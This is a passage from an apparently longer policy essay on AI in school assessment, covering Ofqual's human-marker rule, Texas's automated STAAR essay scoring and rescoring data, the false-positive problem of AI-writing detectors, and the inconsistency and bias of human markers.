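Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates. Ofqual (2024) justified this on the grounds that its rules require human judgement in marking and that AI might be biased, inaccurate or opaque. It updated the policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

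The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking", which Gateway Qualifications quotes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The definition determines what exam boards may do now but doesn't explain why the rule should stay. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) gives a better reason, which is that pupils work for years on the understanding that trained people will mark their exams, and qualifications are worth something only while people trust them. This is a strong objection to a sudden change, but a weaker one to a change that the regulator announces years ahead, because new pupils would start with different expectations.

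Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (Ofqual working paper, January 2026) points out that marking needs different amounts of judgement at different stages. For a multiple-choice question, people use their expertise when they write the question and the answer key, and a machine can do the rest. An essay needs judgement when someone reads it, and even a weak human examiner can at least understand the sentences.

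Williamson also argues that a machine's agreement with human marks doesn't prove that it marks well, because the two can agree while responding to different features. The paper reviews studies in which some engines based on language models gave undeservedly high scores to nonsense written in complex language. Such flaws do more harm in education than in many other fields because pupils learn what gets marks. If an engine rewards long words, schools will teach children to use them, and the children's scores will rise while their writing gets worse.

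Some philosophers reply that AI is held to an unfair standard, since human markers can't fully explain their marks either. Williamson cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's answer that institutions exist partly to correct the failings of individuals. Exam boards train examiners together and monitor their marking during the exam season. But a board could also monitor software this way, by giving it some scripts whose marks have already been agreed. Maclure's point therefore supports strict testing of AI markers more than it supports a permanent ban.

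The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for moving faster. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, says that human markers tire and drift from the standard. It describes a project in which AI marks matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses. People marked the responses where the AI was less confident. The association doesn't name the project or say what the questions were, so the 91% figure is hard to judge, since it would be remarkable for essays but unimpressive for one-word answers.

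### What Texas has found

Texas has used software to score most written answers on its state school tests since December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

The software scores every answer, and people then score at least a quarter of them. Some of these are chosen at random, and the rest because the software has low confidence or detects something unusual. Scorers don't see the software's score, and their own score is final. This avoids the main weakness of the benefit official's job, because scorers can't simply approve the software's score.

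The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares how often scorers gave the same score to a reading or writing answer. Essays get separate scores for ideas and for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The agreement figures for essays are ranges across school years.

| Type of answer | Two people agreed | Software and a person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, on average | 84.8% | 87.1% |
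| Essays: ideas | 61–70% | 60–73% |
| Essays: conventions | 69–76% | 63–76% |

The software agreed with human scorers about as often as they agreed with each other. Its developers trained it to do this, so the result can't settle Williamson's worry about what in an essay the software responds to. Some pupils also receive scores without anyone reading their essays. The software gives a zero to an essay that has eight words or fewer or mostly copies the test's own text. These rules applied to more than 8% of essays in spring 2024.

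Texas schools asked for 64,489 reading tests to be rescored in spring 2026, about three times as many as the year before, and human scorers raised more than 13,300 of the scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). That is about 21% of the tests, but it isn't an error rate, because school districts choose which tests to send and the state never lowers a score on review. Suppose two equally good scorers disagree on 40% of tests, and the second gives the higher score in half of those cases. If the state keeps only the increases, 20% of the scores will rise.

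People had given 42% of the scores that rose, though they score only about a quarter of the answers. Replacing the software with people therefore wouldn't end the disputes. The higher share doesn't show that people are worse than the software, because they score many of the difficult answers.

Other results are harder to explain by chance. In 2025, 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent for rescoring came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). If the original scorer and the rescorer were equally strict and disagreed only at random, at most half the scores would have risen. Either Dallas was very good at finding tests that had been scored too low, or the original scoring was too harsh. A Texas court sided with the state that year in a lawsuit over the tests. Its chief justice observed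 that rescoring shows whether the computer and a person agree, but not necessarily which of them was right.

In Texas, a review of a pupil's STAAR test score costs $50 if the score stays the same. At a Dallas high school where most families have low incomes, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it because the district risked the fee. The principal doubted that parents would have paid it. In 2026 the state began rescoring essays without waiting for a request when a pupil's total was within one point of the next level. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that this affected 23% of the reading tests for grades 3 to 8 in one San Antonio district. Rescoring by default protects children much better than a right to complain, because it directs human attention to cases where a small error changes the outcome and doesn't depend on an adult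 noticing the error.

People can also correct a rule for everyone at once. In a separate review of short typed answers, which the essay software doesn't score, experts gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) quotes an official who gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of an answer they might accept.

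### Accusations based on AI detectors

Software that estimates whether a pupil used AI to write an essay is like the benefit office's fraud tool, because a positive result is an accusation of dishonesty. The reasons for having a person consider the case are therefore stronger than they are for an ordinary mark.

How often such accusations are right depends on how common cheating is. If a share *b* of essays are AI-written, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of flags that are correct is

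$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 2% of the honest ones. It then flags 40 cheats and 19 honest pupils, so about a third of the accusations are false. If it flags only 0.2% of honest essays, about 1 accusation in 20 is false. But at that rate, a country that collects 300,000 essays would still accuse nearly 600 honest pupils.

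Errors can also affect mainly one group. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American pupils. Detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector hardly ever labelled human writing as AI-written in their tests.

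False accusations are hard to disprove, even if they are rare. An honest pupil may have nothing to show except her drafts, if she kept them, whereas the benefit claimant could produce a payslip. In October 2025 Australia's ABC reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, most of them involving AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. One student waited months to be cleared while applying for nursing jobs. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

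Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports that in April 2026 Ofqual advised exam boards to treat detection tools as sources of evidence that don't decide a case alone. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, calls teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against AI cheating, because teachers notice when coursework doesn't match a pupil's earlier work. He also warns that misuse is becoming harder to detect.

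The evidence suggests that teachers miss much AI-written work. In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, and markers failed to flag 94% of them. But those markers didn't know the supposed students and couldn't question them. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain an essay's argument gets evidence that neither the detector nor a second reading could provide. This evidence is imperfect because a nervous child may explain honest work badly.

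England had 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in its main school exams in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier. Misuse is probably far more common. Chowen (2026) reports in *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* that students have admitted misusing AI to Bauckham and begged him not to tell their teachers. More supervision of coursework would reduce both cheating and false accusations. Bauckham has also raised the possibility of linking coursework to a written or spoken exam.

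### What parents, pupils and teachers say

The UK government published research in August 2024 in which about a hundred parents and pupils in England discussed AI in schools, to inform the Department for Education's plans. They were largely comfortable with teachers using AI to help with their work, but more hesitant about pupils using it directly, and worried about losing human contact and about pupils relying on AI too much. They trusted schools far more than technology companies to make decisions about AI.

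This resembles what the citizens' panels said about councils and doctors, which was that people accept the tool if someone they trust is using it. The research is less useful for exam marking, where no teacher who knows the pupil is in charge. The Alan Turing Institute's 2025 workshops with Scottish primary school children were mainly about how children use generative AI themselves. Ofqual's statement that pupils expect human examiners is plausible, but a deliberative study could test it by asking pupils to choose between a faster, more consistent AI mark and a human one.

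LBC also reports a Teacher Tapp survey for Ofqual in which 70% of more than 4,500 teachers in England thought that unsupervised written coursework shouldn't count towards final grades in the main school exams. Many of the teachers Bauckham has met nevertheless urged him not to abolish coursework, because pupils can learn a lot from it. The two views are compatible if pupils still do coursework to learn but it doesn't count towards their final grades.

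### The case against relying on teachers and examiners

Human marking can be inconsistent. In 2018 Ofqual estimated how likely a candidate was to get the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have produced. The probability was about 96% in mathematics but only about 52% in combined English language and literature. Most differences were a single grade, and some reflected reasonable disagreement about an essay. But a pupil who misses a university place by one grade loses just as much whether the inconsistency came from an examiner or a machine.

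Teachers' expectations can also be unfair. Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the same pupils' results in externally marked tests. Teachers underrated Black Caribbean pupils, relative to white pupils with similar test scores, and overrated Chinese and Indian pupils. A teacher who knows a child well enough to recognise grief also knows the child's race, accent and older brother's behaviour. An examiner who has only a candidate number can't use this information, and neither can software given only the text, though the software may respond to features of writing that vary between groups.

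Texas officials say that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, roughly $5 or $6 for each pupil tested, and would delay the results. That seems affordable for a score that affects graduation, but the money could pay for tutors instead. Marking also takes up teachers' time, about six hours a week for secondary teachers in England, according to a 2018 international survey. Useful comments from software the same evening may help a pupil more than a tired teacher's comments two weeks later.

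A school that gives all its marking to software would lose what teachers learn by reading pupils' work. It could instead let software mark routine exercises and have teachers keep reading some essays from every pupil. It could also try saving time on lesson planning first. In a trial that the Education Endowment Foundation reported in 2024, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons, and an expert panel found no drop in the quality of their materials.
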